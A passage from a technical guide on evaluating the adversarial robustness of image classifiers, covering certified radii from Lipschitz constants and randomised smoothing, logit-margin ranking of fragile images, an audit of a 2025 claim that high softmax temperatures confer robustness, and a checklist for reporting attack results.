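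Adding a defence to adversarial training can even make a network less robust than adversarial training alone. Adversarial training needs an attack that finds adversarial examples for the network to learn from. If the added defence stops that attack from finding strong examples, the network learns from weak ones and has little protection against a stronger attack. Tramèr and colleagues found that robustness fell in this way in several of the combined defences they tested. An output layer that saturates cross-entropy could have the same effect, because adversarial training usually uses cross-entropy to generate its adversarial examples.

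If a defence keeps its gain under AutoAttack, that is good evidence that the gain is real, but not proof. Four of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had been tested with AutoAttack, which only partly broke two that their own attacks broke completely. They argue that for any fixed attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. A defence with a new output layer therefore needs testing with at least one attack written for that layer, even when its AutoAttack figure looks plausible.

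## Turning a margin into a distance

A logit margin is a difference between scores, so it can't be compared directly with a perturbation limit, which is a distance between images. To convert the margin into a distance, an evaluator must know how quickly the scores change as the image changes. With a proven upper bound on that rate, the evaluator can calculate a distance within which no adversarial example exists, a guarantee that an attack cannot provide.

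### A guaranteed radius from the logits

A network's Lipschitz constant is the smallest number $L$ such that moving the image by a Euclidean distance $d$ never moves the list of logits by more than $L d$. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) combined this constant with the logit margin to calculate a minimum size for any perturbation that makes the network misclassify the image.

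The derivation has three steps:

1. For a given movement of the logits, the margin shrinks most when the correct logit falls and the runner-up's rises by the same amount $a$.
2. The logits then move a distance of $\sqrt{2}\,a$ and the margin shrinks by $2a$, which is $\sqrt{2}$ times the distance.
3. A perturbation of size $\epsilon$ moves the logits by at most $L\epsilon$, so it shrinks the margin by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\epsilon$.

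The predicted class therefore cannot change if

$$\epsilon < \frac{\text{logit margin}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

For logits (5, 3, 1) and $L = 4$, the margin is 2 and the radius is $2/(1.414 \times 4)$, or 0.354. The nearest tie is at (4, 4, 1), a distance of 1.414 from the original logits. The logits move at most 4 units per unit of change in the image, so reaching a tie takes a perturbation of at least 0.354. Multiplying all the logits by ten raises the margin to 20 and $L$ to 40, which leaves the radius at 0.354.

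This radius is Euclidean, so it can't be compared directly with a limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel value. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image by a Euclidean distance of 1.74. A Euclidean radius of 0.354 guarantees safety only against changes of up to about 1.6/255 in every value.

### The same calculation with probabilities

The argument also works for the probability margin, with the sensitivity of the probabilities in place of $L$. Softmax at temperature 1 never moves the probabilities by more than half the distance that the logits moved. (For a small change of length 1 in the logits, the greatest possible response equals the variance of the individual changes, weighted by the class probabilities. A variance is at most a quarter of the squared range, and the squared range here is at most 2.)

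With $L = 4$ for the logits, the probabilities therefore have a Lipschitz constant of at most 2. The probability margin for (5, 3, 1) is 0.750, which gives a radius of $0.750/(1.414 \times 2)$, or 0.265. The table shows both calculations for logits multiplied by a constant.

| Factor | $L$ for the logits | Logit margin | Radius from logits | Probability margin | Radius from probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
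| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.354 | 0.073 | 0.257 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.354 | 0.421 | 0.297 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.354 | 0.750 | 0.265 |
| 10 | 40 | 20 | 0.354 | 1.000 | 0.035 |

The classifier makes the same decisions in every row, so the true distance to the decision boundary doesn't change. The radius computed from probabilities falls sharply at a factor of 10 because the probability margin can't exceed 1, while the bound on its sensitivity keeps growing. That bound assumes the worst case for softmax, in which two classes have a probability of 0.5 each. The image with logits (50, 30, 10) is far from that case, and a bound that took this into account would shrink the radius less.

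This version of the bound is never larger than the one from logits, because the probability margin is at most half the logit margin. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) uses a looser constant of 1 for softmax, which would halve every radius in the last column.

### Finding the sensitivity

Both calculations need a value for $L$, and computing it exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast for every network. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gives an easy upper bound. In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) compared this product with a local estimate. They got the estimate by using gradients to search for the greatest sensitivity within a distance of 0.15 of an image. They tested ResNet-110, which is an ordinary design, and LiResNet,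 which is designed to keep the constant small. The noise in the table is the standard deviation of the random noise added to training images.

| Network | Training noise | Local estimate | Product over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 0 | 235 | $2.34 \times 10^{10}$ |
| ResNet-110 | 1.0 | 3.8 | $1.32 \times 10^{11}$ |
| LiResNet | 0 | 22 | 37 |
| LiResNet | 0.5 | 4.8 | 6 |

For a margin of 2 on the ResNet-110 trained without noise, the product gives a guaranteed radius of $6 \times 10^{-11}$, which is too small to be useful. The local estimate gives 0.006, which may be too large because a search can miss the point where the network is most sensitive and so underestimate $L$. On LiResNet the two values are close enough for the guaranteed bound to be informative.

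CLEVER, a score that Weng and colleagues proposed in 2018, also estimates the sensitivity locally. It samples random points around the image and computes the gradient of the logit margin at each one. From the largest gradients in the sample, it estimates the maximum over the whole neighbourhood, using the statistics of extreme values. Dividing the margin by this estimate gives the score. (Because CLEVER measures the sensitivity of the margin itself, it doesn't need the factor of $\sqrt{2}$.)

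Goodfellow objected in the same year that gradient masking makes CLEVER overestimate the distance. CLEVER estimates a lower bound on the distance by dividing the margin by a sensitivity estimated from sampled gradients. If those gradients are misleadingly small, the estimated bound is too high. Suppose the margin is 2 and its gradient has length 0.5 almost everywhere near the image, but length 100 in a region that fills a millionth of the neighbourhood. A sample of 50,000 random points has a 95% chance of missing that region. If it does, the estimated bound is about 4, while the true sensitivity guarantees a radius of only 0.02.

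Weng and colleagues replied by extending CLEVER to defences that put a non-differentiable step in front of the network. The extension replaces that step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. This helps when the evaluator knows which step hides the gradient, but the result is still an estimate from samples. An evaluator should also run CLEVER on logits, because the gradient of a saturated probability margin can round to zero, which would make the estimated radius infinite.

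### Ranking images by their logit margin

Estimating a sensitivity for every image takes a lot of computation. If the sensitivity were about the same for all images on one network, an evaluator could skip the estimation and rank the images by logit margin alone. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*.

A network is margin-consistent if, for any two images, the one with the smaller logit margin is also closer to the decision boundary. The margin here is the largest logit minus the second largest, whichever class is correct, so a misclassified image can also have a large margin. An image is fragile if its prediction can change within a given perturbation limit, and robust otherwise. Margin consistency is provably equivalent to having, for every limit, a threshold on the logit margin that perfectly separates the fragile images from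 the robust ones.

They tested 32 adversarially trained networks, 19 for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100. For each of the 10,000 test images, they estimated the distance to the boundary with FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, and set no limit on the perturbation size. They then computed Kendall's rank correlation between distance and logit margin, which is the share of image pairs that the two measures order the same way minus the share they order oppositely. A value of 0.75 therefore means agreement on 87.5% of pairs.

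| Networks | Rank correlation | AUROC for fragile images at 8/255 | Robust images flagged when catching 95% of fragile ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 for CIFAR-10 | 0.68 to 0.82 | 92.95% to 97.86% | 13.26% to 32.76% |
| 13 for CIFAR-100 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 94.43% to 98.01% | 12.36% to 30.40% |
| Ding and colleagues (CIFAR-10) | 0.28 | 67.49% | 82.56% |
| Xu and colleagues (CIFAR-10) | 0.43 | 83.30% | 83.42% |

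On 30 of the 32 networks, a single pass through the network therefore gives a good indication of which images are fragile. The pattern also held for ten networks trained for the $\ell_2$ norm, where correlations ranged from 0.66 to 0.80, and for five ImageNet networks, where they ranged from 0.63 to 0.78 on 1,000 images.

Both failures come from training methods that try to push the decision boundary away from the images. One of these methods is Ding and colleagues' MMA, but MMA alone doesn't explain the failure, because an MMA network trained for the $\ell_2$ norm reached a correlation of 0.66.

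A small Lipschitz constant guarantees that an image with a large margin is far from the boundary, but an image with a small margin can also be far away if the logits change slowly around it, so a small constant does not make a network margin-consistent. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that consistency arises when the layers before the last one roughly preserve distances in the directions that lead to the boundary. In support, they found that the distance between an image and its nearest adversarial example correlated with the distance between the features of the two images, and that this feature distance correlated with the logit margin.

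The last layer adds an assumption of its own. In the space of features $h$, the Euclidean distance to the boundary between the predicted class $i$ and another class $j$ is

$$\frac{z_i - z_j}{\lVert w_i - w_j\rVert}$$

where $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the two classes' weights. Ranking by logit margin ignores the denominator, which is harmless if all the classes' weights are equally far apart. Suppose that the logits are (5, 3, 1) and that the first class's weights are 2 away from the second's and 5 away from the third's. The distances are then 1 and 0.8, so the nearest boundary belongs to the class with the lowest logit. In practice this mattered little. Using the exact distance changed the rank correlation by at most 0.04 on the 26 networks for which they report it, although on one network it cut the share of robust images flagged from 30.93% to 25.73%.

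For the two networks that failed, Ngnawé and colleagues used 5,000 training images to train a small extra network that took the features as input and predicted the estimated distance. The correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.57 on one and from 0.43 to 0.62 on the other. The features therefore contained information about distance that the logit margin did not capture.

All these distances come from an attack, so they are upper bounds on the true ones. Ngnawé and colleagues checked them by comparing the robust accuracy from AutoAttack with the share of images that were correctly classified and had an estimated distance above 8/255. The average difference was 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100. On a defence that defeats the FAB attack, the estimated distances would be too large, and a correlation with them would be weak evidence of a correlation with the true distances.

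The ranking can also reduce the computation needed for an evaluation. An evaluator attacks 500 random images, finds the logit margin that best separates the fragile ones, and then counts how many of the 10,000 test images are correctly classified with a larger margin. The resulting estimate was close to the published robust accuracy for the margin-consistent networks, but not for the two that were not margin-consistent. CLEVER could serve a similar purpose, but its random sampling requires much more computation than one forward pass per image.

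### Smaller margins on more robust networks

The threshold on the logit margin must come from the network under test. On the CIFAR-10 networks, the threshold that caught 95% of fragile images ranged from 1.20 to 11.04. An image with a margin of 5 would count as robust on the network with the lowest threshold and fragile on the one with the highest. The network with the highest threshold had a robust accuracy of 36.91%, compared with 51.06% for the one with the lowest, so larger margins did not indicate a more robust network.

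Comparing ordinary with adversarial training also shows, more starkly, that a larger logit margin need not mean greater robustness. Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, trained ResNet-18 networks in both ways on CIFAR-10, three times each. The ordinary networks had a clean accuracy of 94.5% and a robust accuracy of 0.00%, while the adversarially trained ones had 74.0% and 41.5%. Yet the gap between the two largest logits was much smaller in the adversarially trained networks, where it was most often near zero and rarely above five.

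Within an adversarially trained network, though, images with large gaps were far more likely to survive the attack. Seguin and colleagues found no such relation in the ordinary networks, where the attack succeeded on essentially every image.

Dividing by a sensitivity removes the apparent contradiction, because adversarial training can shrink the margins and still increase the distances if it shrinks the sensitivity by a larger factor. Suppose an ordinary network has a margin of 10 and a sensitivity of 235, like the local estimate for ResNet-110 trained without noise. Its radius is 0.030. A network with a margin of 2 and a sensitivity of 3.8 has a radius of 0.372, about twelve times larger.

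Small margins don't cause this robustness, since dividing the logits by a constant would shrink the margins without changing any prediction. Seguin and colleagues likewise doubt that a simple penalty on the logits could make a network robust, because the adversarially trained networks also differed in which images they were confident about and how they ranked the wrong classes.

### Certifying from votes on noisy copies

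Randomised smoothing gives a guaranteed radius without needing the network's Lipschitz constant. It builds a new classifier that adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, asks the network to classify the noisy copy, repeats this many times and predicts the class with the most votes. If a noisy copy gets the winning class with probability $p_A$ above one half, no perturbation with a Euclidean size below

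$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

changes the new classifier's prediction. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. A share of 0.9 gives 1.28, so with $\sigma = 0.5$ the radius is 0.64.

The formula gives the distance to a flat decision boundary. If the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations of the noise away from the image, the noise crosses it in 10% of draws, so the vote share is 0.9. Moving the image to the boundary lowers the share to one half. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that no other shape of boundary with the same vote share allows a smaller perturbation to change the result.

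The probability $p_A$ is the winning class's share of the votes, so it differs from the network's confidence on a single image. A noisy copy counts as one vote whether the network gives that class a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. Multiplying the logits by ten therefore changes neither the votes nor the radius. The guarantee covers only the classifier that decides by vote, so the underlying network may still be easy to fool.

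The evaluator cannot compute $p_A$ exactly, so they estimate it from a sample and use a lower confidence bound. *RRISE* (2026) reports that this can take up to 100,000 noisy copies per ImageNet image and more than 1,500 GPU-hours for 50,000 images. The sample size limits the radius even when every vote agrees. With an error risk of 0.1% per image, 10,000 unanimous votes give a radius of at most $3.20\sigma$, and 100,000 give at most $3.81\sigma$.

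The formula assumes that a single rival gets all the remaining votes. When several classes share them, a version with the runner-up's share $p_B$ gives a larger radius:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

With shares of 0.45 and 0.10, this gives $0.58\sigma$, while the simpler formula gives no guarantee. However, the evaluator must bound the shares of all the classes at once, which means splitting the 0.1% error risk among them. On ImageNet, each of the 1,000 classes gets a risk of one in a million. In 2025, Delattre and colleagues split the risk fewer ways by using a small initial sample to merge unlikely classes, which typically left three to five groups.

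### Averaging probabilities instead of votes

Smoothing can also average the network's probabilities over the noisy copies and put the averages into the same two-class formula. The result then depends on the map from logits to probabilities. Voting corresponds to argmax, which gives the top class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Softmax spreads the probability over all the classes. Sparsemax picks the list of probabilities closest to the logits in Euclidean distance, which often sets small probabilities to exactly zero. For logits (5, 3, 1) at a temperature of 4, the three maps give the following values.

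| Map | Output |
|---|---|
| Argmax | 1, 0, 0 |
| Softmax | 0.506, 0.307, 0.186 |
| Sparsemax | 0.75, 0.25, 0 |

An invented two-class example shows how much the map can matter. In each row, the classifier favours the correct class on 80% of the noisy copies and the other class on 20%. The correct class is listed first. The radii do not account for sampling error.

| Logits in 80% of copies | Logits in 20% of copies | Radius from votes | Radius from softmax | Softmax with logits ten times larger |
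|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (0, 1) | $0.84\sigma$ | $0.90\sigma$ | $0.84\sigma$ |
| (1, 0) | (0, 3) | $0.84\sigma$ | $0.24\sigma$ | $0.84\sigma$ |

Averaging softmax probabilities helps when the network is more confident on the copies it gets right than on those it gets wrong, and hurts in the opposite case. Scaling up the logits, which is equivalent to lowering the temperature, brings the softmax result closer to the result from votes. The scale of the logits therefore affects a certificate based on averaged probabilities but not one based on votes.

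Sampling error is a second reason to avoid argmax. If a copy's logits are nearly tied, a little noise can switch its vote between 0 and 1 but barely changes its softmax probability. Less variation between copies allows a tighter confidence bound. With 10,000 copies and a risk of 0.1%, the bound that Delattre and colleagues used in 2023 lowers an average by 0.021 when the variance is 0.25, the largest possible value, and by 0.006 when the variance is 0.01. For a unanimous vote, their bound is worse than the usual bound for votes, giving a radius of at most $2.92\sigma$ instead of $3.20\sigma$.

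Their procedure tries argmax, softmax and sparsemax with 50 temperatures between 0.01 and 50. For each image, it uses one set of noisy copies to choose the combination with the largest radius and a fresh set to certify the radius for that combination. They applied it to an existing system that removes noise from each copy before classifying it. The table shows certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a guaranteed radius of at least the stated size.

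| Data set and noise | Radius | Votes | Chosen map and temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\sigma = 1$ | 0.3 | 39.15% | 51.23% |
| CIFAR-10, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 0.5 | 50.43% | 55.48% |
| CIFAR-10, best of three noise levels | 0.5 | 58.25% | 60.22% |
| ImageNet, $\sigma = 1$ | 0.5 | 49.05% | 55.56% |
| ImageNet, best of three noise levels | 0.5 | 69.57% | 69.84% |

The 12-point gain in the top row occurs at a noise level too high for such a small radius. When each method uses its best noise level, the gain at a radius of 0.5 is two points on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on ImageNet. The comparison changes both the confidence bound and the map, so even these gains can't be attributed to the map alone.

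Choosing the map for each image also weakens the guarantee. Suppose the procedure selects softmax at temperature 2 for a photograph and certifies a radius of 0.5. The classifier smoothed with that map and temperature gives every image within the radius the same class. But a deployed system would run the selection again on the attacked image and might select sparsemax, to which the certificate doesn't apply. Fixing one map and temperature for all images before the evaluation would avoid this problem.

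Smoothing can also use a known Lipschitz constant. The 2023 paper proves that noise of the right size lowers the bound on the smoothed classifier's sensitivity by up to 21% compared with using either the network's constant or the noise alone, which can make the radius about 26% larger. On a CIFAR-10 network built to have a constant of 5, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25 was 27.18% from the constant alone, 28.17% from smoothing alone and 39.09% from both. Certifying with the constant alone took 0.004 seconds per image, compared with 0.9 seconds for the other two methods, and its guarantee holds with certainty for the network itself.

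For networks without a known constant, the 2025 paper by Delattre and colleagues uses a local estimate in a similar formula. On LiResNet, the resulting accuracy was closer than the standard certified accuracy to the accuracy under a PGD attack. Because an estimated constant can't support a guarantee, they present this as an approximation that helps explain the difference between certified and measured robustness.

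### A confidence threshold inside the vote

Some smoothed classifiers discard noisy copies of the image on which the network's confidence is low. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) re-examines a published classifier that counts a vote only if the network's largest softmax probability is above 0.9. The released code computes the winner's share of the retained votes and puts a lower bound on that share into the usual radius formula, $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

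That formula needs each class's share of all the noisy copies. Suppose that 60% of the copies fail the threshold, 38% pass and vote "cat", and 2% pass and vote "dog". The cat's share of the retained votes is 0.95, and putting that into the formula gives a radius of $1.64\sigma$. This radius is not valid, because a perturbation changes which copies pass as well as how they vote. Putting the shares of all copies, 0.38 and 0.02, into the two-class formula gives a valid radius of only $0.87\sigma$, and some networks with these shares change their answer just beyond it.

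The threshold also makes the certificate depend on the scale of the logits. Dividing them all by ten could push most copies below a confidence of 0.9, leaving few or no votes to count.

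## Auditing and reporting a robustness figure

A robustness figure can be far too high even if the researchers recorded every result correctly. A reader can often notice this before running any attack by comparing a paper's numbers with one another and with results for other networks. A 2025 study of softmax temperature is a good example.

### A claim of 94% robust accuracy

Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, trained classifiers at softmax temperatures from 0.1 to 100, then evaluated and attacked them at temperature 1. Defensive distillation also changes the temperature to 1 after training, but it uses soft labels from a first network as well.

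One network was a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, and another was a vision transformer pretrained on a much larger set of photographs and then fine-tuned. The networks in the table were all for CIFAR-10 and had no adversarial training. The attacks were 20-step PGD on the cross-entropy loss and an attack labelled C&W, both with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Training temperature | ResNet-50, clean | ResNet-50, PGD | ResNet-50, C&W | Transformer, clean | Transformer, PGD | Transformer, C&W |
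|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% | 98.29% | 0% | 31.69% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% | 98.06% | 89.07% | 31.89% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% | 98.23% | 97.10% | 38.21% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% | 98.07% | 97.87% | 38.26% |

Xuan and colleagues conclude that high training temperatures make networks much more robust to untargeted gradient attacks.

### What the published numbers rule out

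Any attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the ResNet-50 trained at temperature 100 has a robust accuracy of at most 37.32%, its accuracy under the C&W attack. This is already below the 44.04% accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network under AutoAttack.

The C&W figure is unreliable. At temperature 1, C&W left 19.19% accuracy on a network that PGD reduced to 0%, so it missed adversarial examples for almost a fifth of the test images. At temperature 10, accuracy under C&W rose to 39.79%, but PGD shows that at most 0.56% of the images were safe. Since the C&W figure can double without any real gain in robustness, its rise to 37.32% at temperature 100 is weak evidence of greater robustness.

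Some versions of C&W are known to be weak under this kind of limit. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of gradient attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks. The $\ell_\infty$ version of C&W was among the five worst, and fooled the networks on only 86.2% of images even with no limit on the perturbation. Part of this weakness may come from the benchmark, which shortened the attack to stay within 2,000 passes through the network. Xuan and colleagues do not give the settings of their C&W attack.

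The claim also looks odd beside results for other networks. As of April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench at 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June. That entry, by Bartoldson and colleagues, is a very large network trained adversarially with 300 million extra synthetic images. The temperature-trained ResNet-50 would beat it by more than 20 points without adversarial training. An ordinarily trained network on the same leaderboard scores 0.0%. The leaderboard's figures come from AutoAttack, a much harder test than 20-step PGD.

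Clean accuracy is another clue, because robust networks usually have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that the gap has narrowed but is still substantial. Here, clean accuracy rose slightly with temperature. A new method could break both patterns, but a claim this unusual needs a stronger test than it received.

### Two explanations

A cross-entropy attack usually pushes an image toward the most likely wrong class. After training at a high temperature, an image's features are almost equally far from the weights of all the wrong classes. Xuan and colleagues argue that this explains the result, because no wrong class stands out and the attack therefore has no clear direction.

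They also write that the attack gradients are "not attenuated", because the attack uses temperature 1, but later they attribute part of the robustness to small gradients. These statements are hard to reconcile, and small gradients would not stop PGD anyway, because its steps use only the gradient's sign.

Another possible explanation is the scale of the logits. Dividing the logits by 100 during training tends to make them about 100 times larger, as happened in defensive distillation. Suppose a ten-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 at its training temperature, and the other nine classes share the rest equally. After the division, the correct class's logit is 6.8 higher than each of the others. The table shows this lead at temperature 1, where an attack would have to overcome it.

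| Training temperature | Lead at temperature 1 | Cross-entropy gradient in 32-bit arithmetic | Reported accuracy of ResNet-50 under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 | Accurate | 0% |
| 10 | 68 | Wrong-class terms survive | 0.56% |
| 30 | 204 | Zero | 91.09% |
| 100 | 679 | Zero | 94.29% |

The gradient disappears at a lead of about 104, and accuracy under PGD jumps between the temperatures on either side of that limit. For the transformer, the jump comes between temperatures 1 and 10. For the same explanation to hold, the transformer would need a lead above 10.4 at the training temperature, which corresponds to a confidence above about 0.9997. That is plausible for a network with 98% clean accuracy.

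This explanation is an inference from the published accuracies, because Xuan and colleagues did not count zero gradients. Their analysis does contain a hint of it. They observe that early in an attack the gradient has no noticeable part belonging to the correct class. In exact arithmetic, the weight on the correct class always equals minus the sum of the weights on all the others:

$$p_y - 1 = -\sum_{i \neq y} p_i$$

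The correct class's part can therefore vanish on its own only through rounding.

Large logits would also make it less likely that the wrong classes get similar weights in the attack. If the logits of two wrong classes differ by 0.05 after division by a training temperature of 100, they differ by 5 at temperature 1, and one class gets about 148 times the weight of the other.

### Why targeted attacks count

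Xuan and colleagues concede that their networks are not robust to targeted attacks. They count DLR and FAB as targeted because each pushes the image toward a particular wrong class, which the method picks automatically. By that criterion, the C&W loss is also targeted, because it is the numerator of DLR and uses the same wrong class.

The distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks matters little for robust accuracy, since an attacker who wants any wrong answer can aim at a particular one. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying both kinds, because many untargeted attacks lower the correct class's score while targeted ones raise another class's score. The 94.29% figure therefore measures how often one attack failed.

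### Runs that would settle it

Anyone with the saved network could test these explanations without retraining it.

| Run | If large logits remove the gradient | If no wrong class stands out | If the network is robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count zero gradients at temperature 1 | Most are zero | Few are zero | Few are zero |
| PGD on cross-entropy, logits divided by 100 | Accuracy falls steeply | Accuracy stays high | Accuracy stays high |
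| PGD on C&W or DLR | Accuracy falls steeply | Accuracy falls steeply | Accuracy stays high |
| Targeted margin losses, one per wrong class | Accuracy falls steeply | Accuracy falls steeply | Accuracy stays high |
| PGD on cross-entropy, limit of 255/255 | Accuracy stays above 0% | Accuracy may stay above 0% | Accuracy falls to 0% |

The first two runs distinguish between the two explanations, and the next two test the robustness claim itself. High accuracy in the second row would not establish the claim, because rescaling can fail to help the attack even on a network with no robustness, as it did on the class-centre defence. Repeating the attack in 64-bit arithmetic is a less reliable check here. That precision can handle a lead of 679, but not the lead of about 910 that a training confidence of 0.999 would give.

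Xuan and colleagues make a second, more modest claim about adversarial training. They varied the temperature only in the loss on clean images and kept it at 1 in the loss on attacked images. Accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 42.63% to 49.16% at temperature 70, while clean accuracy fell from 85.67% to 84.28%. This gain is more plausible, because training on attacked images at temperature 1 discourages the network from relying on extreme logits. But the trend is uneven, since accuracy under PGD fell to 40.95% at temperature 10. RobustBench lists another ResNet-50, from 2019, with 49.25% accuracy under AutoAttack, a harder test. Running AutoAttack on the new networks would show how much of the gain is real.

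### An audit for any network

The same checks work on other networks. The order below puts those that need the least computation first.

1. Find out which output the attack reads. Print the values for a few images and the lowest cross-entropy in the log. The warning signs are values that sum to 1, or a ten-class loss that never falls below 1.46.
2. On correctly classified images, measure the gap between the two largest logits and the share of gradient entries that are exactly zero. Many zeros are a warning, as are gaps above about 17 in 32-bit arithmetic.
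3. Run the scaling test, with factors on both sides of 1. Be suspicious if any factor lowers accuracy by more than the same number of extra random starts would.
4. Attack with several losses, including cross-entropy, C&W and a targeted margin loss, and add an attack that uses no gradients. Give the gradient attacks the same numbers of steps and restarts. A difference of tens of points between losses suggests that one of them has failed, and so does a gradient-free attack that beats the gradient attacks.
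5. Double the number of steps and try other step sizes. If accuracy keeps falling, the attack has not converged.
6. Combine the attacks image by image, counting an image as lost if any of them succeeds. If the combined accuracy is well below that of every single attack, each attack is missing images that another finds, and further attacks would probably find more.
7. Raise the perturbation limit in stages up to 255/255. Accuracy should never rise along the way, and it should end at 0%. Anything else points to a faulty attack.
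8. Write an attack for this particular network, using whatever the earlier steps revealed. An evaluation that contains only standard attacks at their default settings is incomplete, however many it contains.

Carlini and colleagues also suggest checking that stronger attacks outperform weaker ones. An attack with many steps should beat a single-step attack. An attack with full access to the network should beat one that transfers images from another network, as well as random noise, which they suggest testing with at least 10,000 draws per image. They advise comparing results on individual images as well as averages, because images on which only the weaker attack succeeds may reveal what is wrong with the stronger one.

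They also recommend running each attack on a similar network without the defence, where it should succeed. The C&W attack in the temperature study does not pass this test, because it fails on almost a fifth of the images when run against the ordinary ResNet-50.

An evaluator has to decide how large a difference between the results of gradient-based and gradient-free attacks should raise an alarm. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) added a warning to AutoAttack that appears when Square Attack, which is gradient-free, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond the gradient attacks. The testing software in *Auto-ART* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.15 for the discrepancy between the two kinds of attack. If that means 15 points of accuracy, it would miss Xiao and colleagues' defence, on which Square Attack beat targeted DLR by about 12 points. The smaller threshold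 is safer, since a false alarm only leads to another test.

Passing every check does not prove that a network is robust. Carlini and colleagues call their checklist neither necessary nor sufficient, and warn against following it without thinking about the specific defence.

### What one standard attack can miss

RobustBench uses a shared test, AutoAttack, to make networks easier to compare, and it restricts entries so that the test works on them. In general, a classifier must have nonzero gradients with respect to the pixels, make no random choices and run no optimisation loop while classifying. Entrants need a public paper and must share the trained network with the maintainers, who run AutoAttack themselves. The maintainers may temporarily accept a network without its weights, but they mark its result as unverified.

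A temperature-trained network would probably satisfy these rules, because its logits still change with the pixels even when the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. Targeted DLR, one of AutoAttack's four parts, would probably expose the fault.

AutoAttack can still overstate a defence's robustness, and the leaderboard has a separate column for the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. In three cases, the apparent gain from adding a component to an existing network disappears when the figures in that column are used.

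| Added component | Base network, best known | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the top-ranked network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on a network by Peng and colleagues | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Stable neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Under AutoAttack alone, the first row would lead the leaderboard. MeanSparse modifies the features inside a trained network, and its lower figures come from APGD with a smooth approximation of the step that blocks the gradient. For the neural ODE, the successful attack made adversarial examples on the base network and transferred them. The added components may not have made the networks less robust, since the base networks may not have been attacked as thoroughly. But the gains measured with AutoAttack are not evidence of an improvement.

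RobustBench treats AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary. Croce and colleagues invite outside evaluations partly because they worry that researchers will tune new defences to AutoAttack.

Even the same named attack can vary greatly in strength. Cinà and colleagues scored each implementation by how close its adversarial examples came to the smallest successful changes that any attack in their comparison found. They plotted robust accuracy against the perturbation limit and calculated

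$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A^*}$$

Here $\rho$ is the clean accuracy and $\epsilon_0$ is the limit at which all the attacks together leave no image correctly classified. $A$ is the area under the curve for one attack, and $A^*$ is the area for all the attacks together. With $\rho = 0.9$, $\epsilon_0 = 10$, $A = 5$ and $A^* = 3$, the score is (9 − 5)/(9 − 3), or 67%.

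No implementation averaged 100% across the networks. On ImageNet with the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the original APGD code scored 39.1%, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 97%. Cinà and colleagues note that the original code used cross-entropy by default and AdvLib used DLR. They did not test a change in the loss alone, so other differences in the code may have contributed. In another library, APGD made five random starts by default instead of one, which used up the fixed number of passes sooner. That version scored about 26% for the $\ell_1$ norm, which limits the sum of the pixel changes, compared with 91% for the original.

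Their scores are also limited because they tested only untargeted objectives, used default settings and left out gradient-free attacks. The reference is the best result in their comparison, which may be far from the true optimum.

The best two attacks that Croce and colleagues knew of differed by only 0.03 points on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, so a new attack also needs testing on less familiar networks.

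### What to report

A report should give enough detail for readers to repeat the attack and notice any of the faults above. The invented example below shows that this takes little space.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Data and limit | CIFAR-10, ten classes, all 10,000 test images, $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 |
| Clean accuracy | 86.0% |
| Output that the attack reads | Logits, with the softmax layer removed |
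| Temperature | 1 in training, in the attack and in use |
| Precision | 32-bit throughout |
| Scale of the logits | Median gap of 3.1 on clean images; no zero gradients |
| Gradient attacks | 100 steps, five restarts, step size 2/255 |
| Cross-entropy, logits multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10 | 52.9%, 52.4% and 51.8%; 51.5% combined |
| C&W loss | 50.6% |
| Targeted DLR, nine targets | 49.4% |
| Square Attack, 5,000 queries | 56.2% |
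| Adaptive attack, described in full | 49.2% |
| Worst case per image | 48.9% |
| Limit of 255/255 | 0% under every gradient attack |

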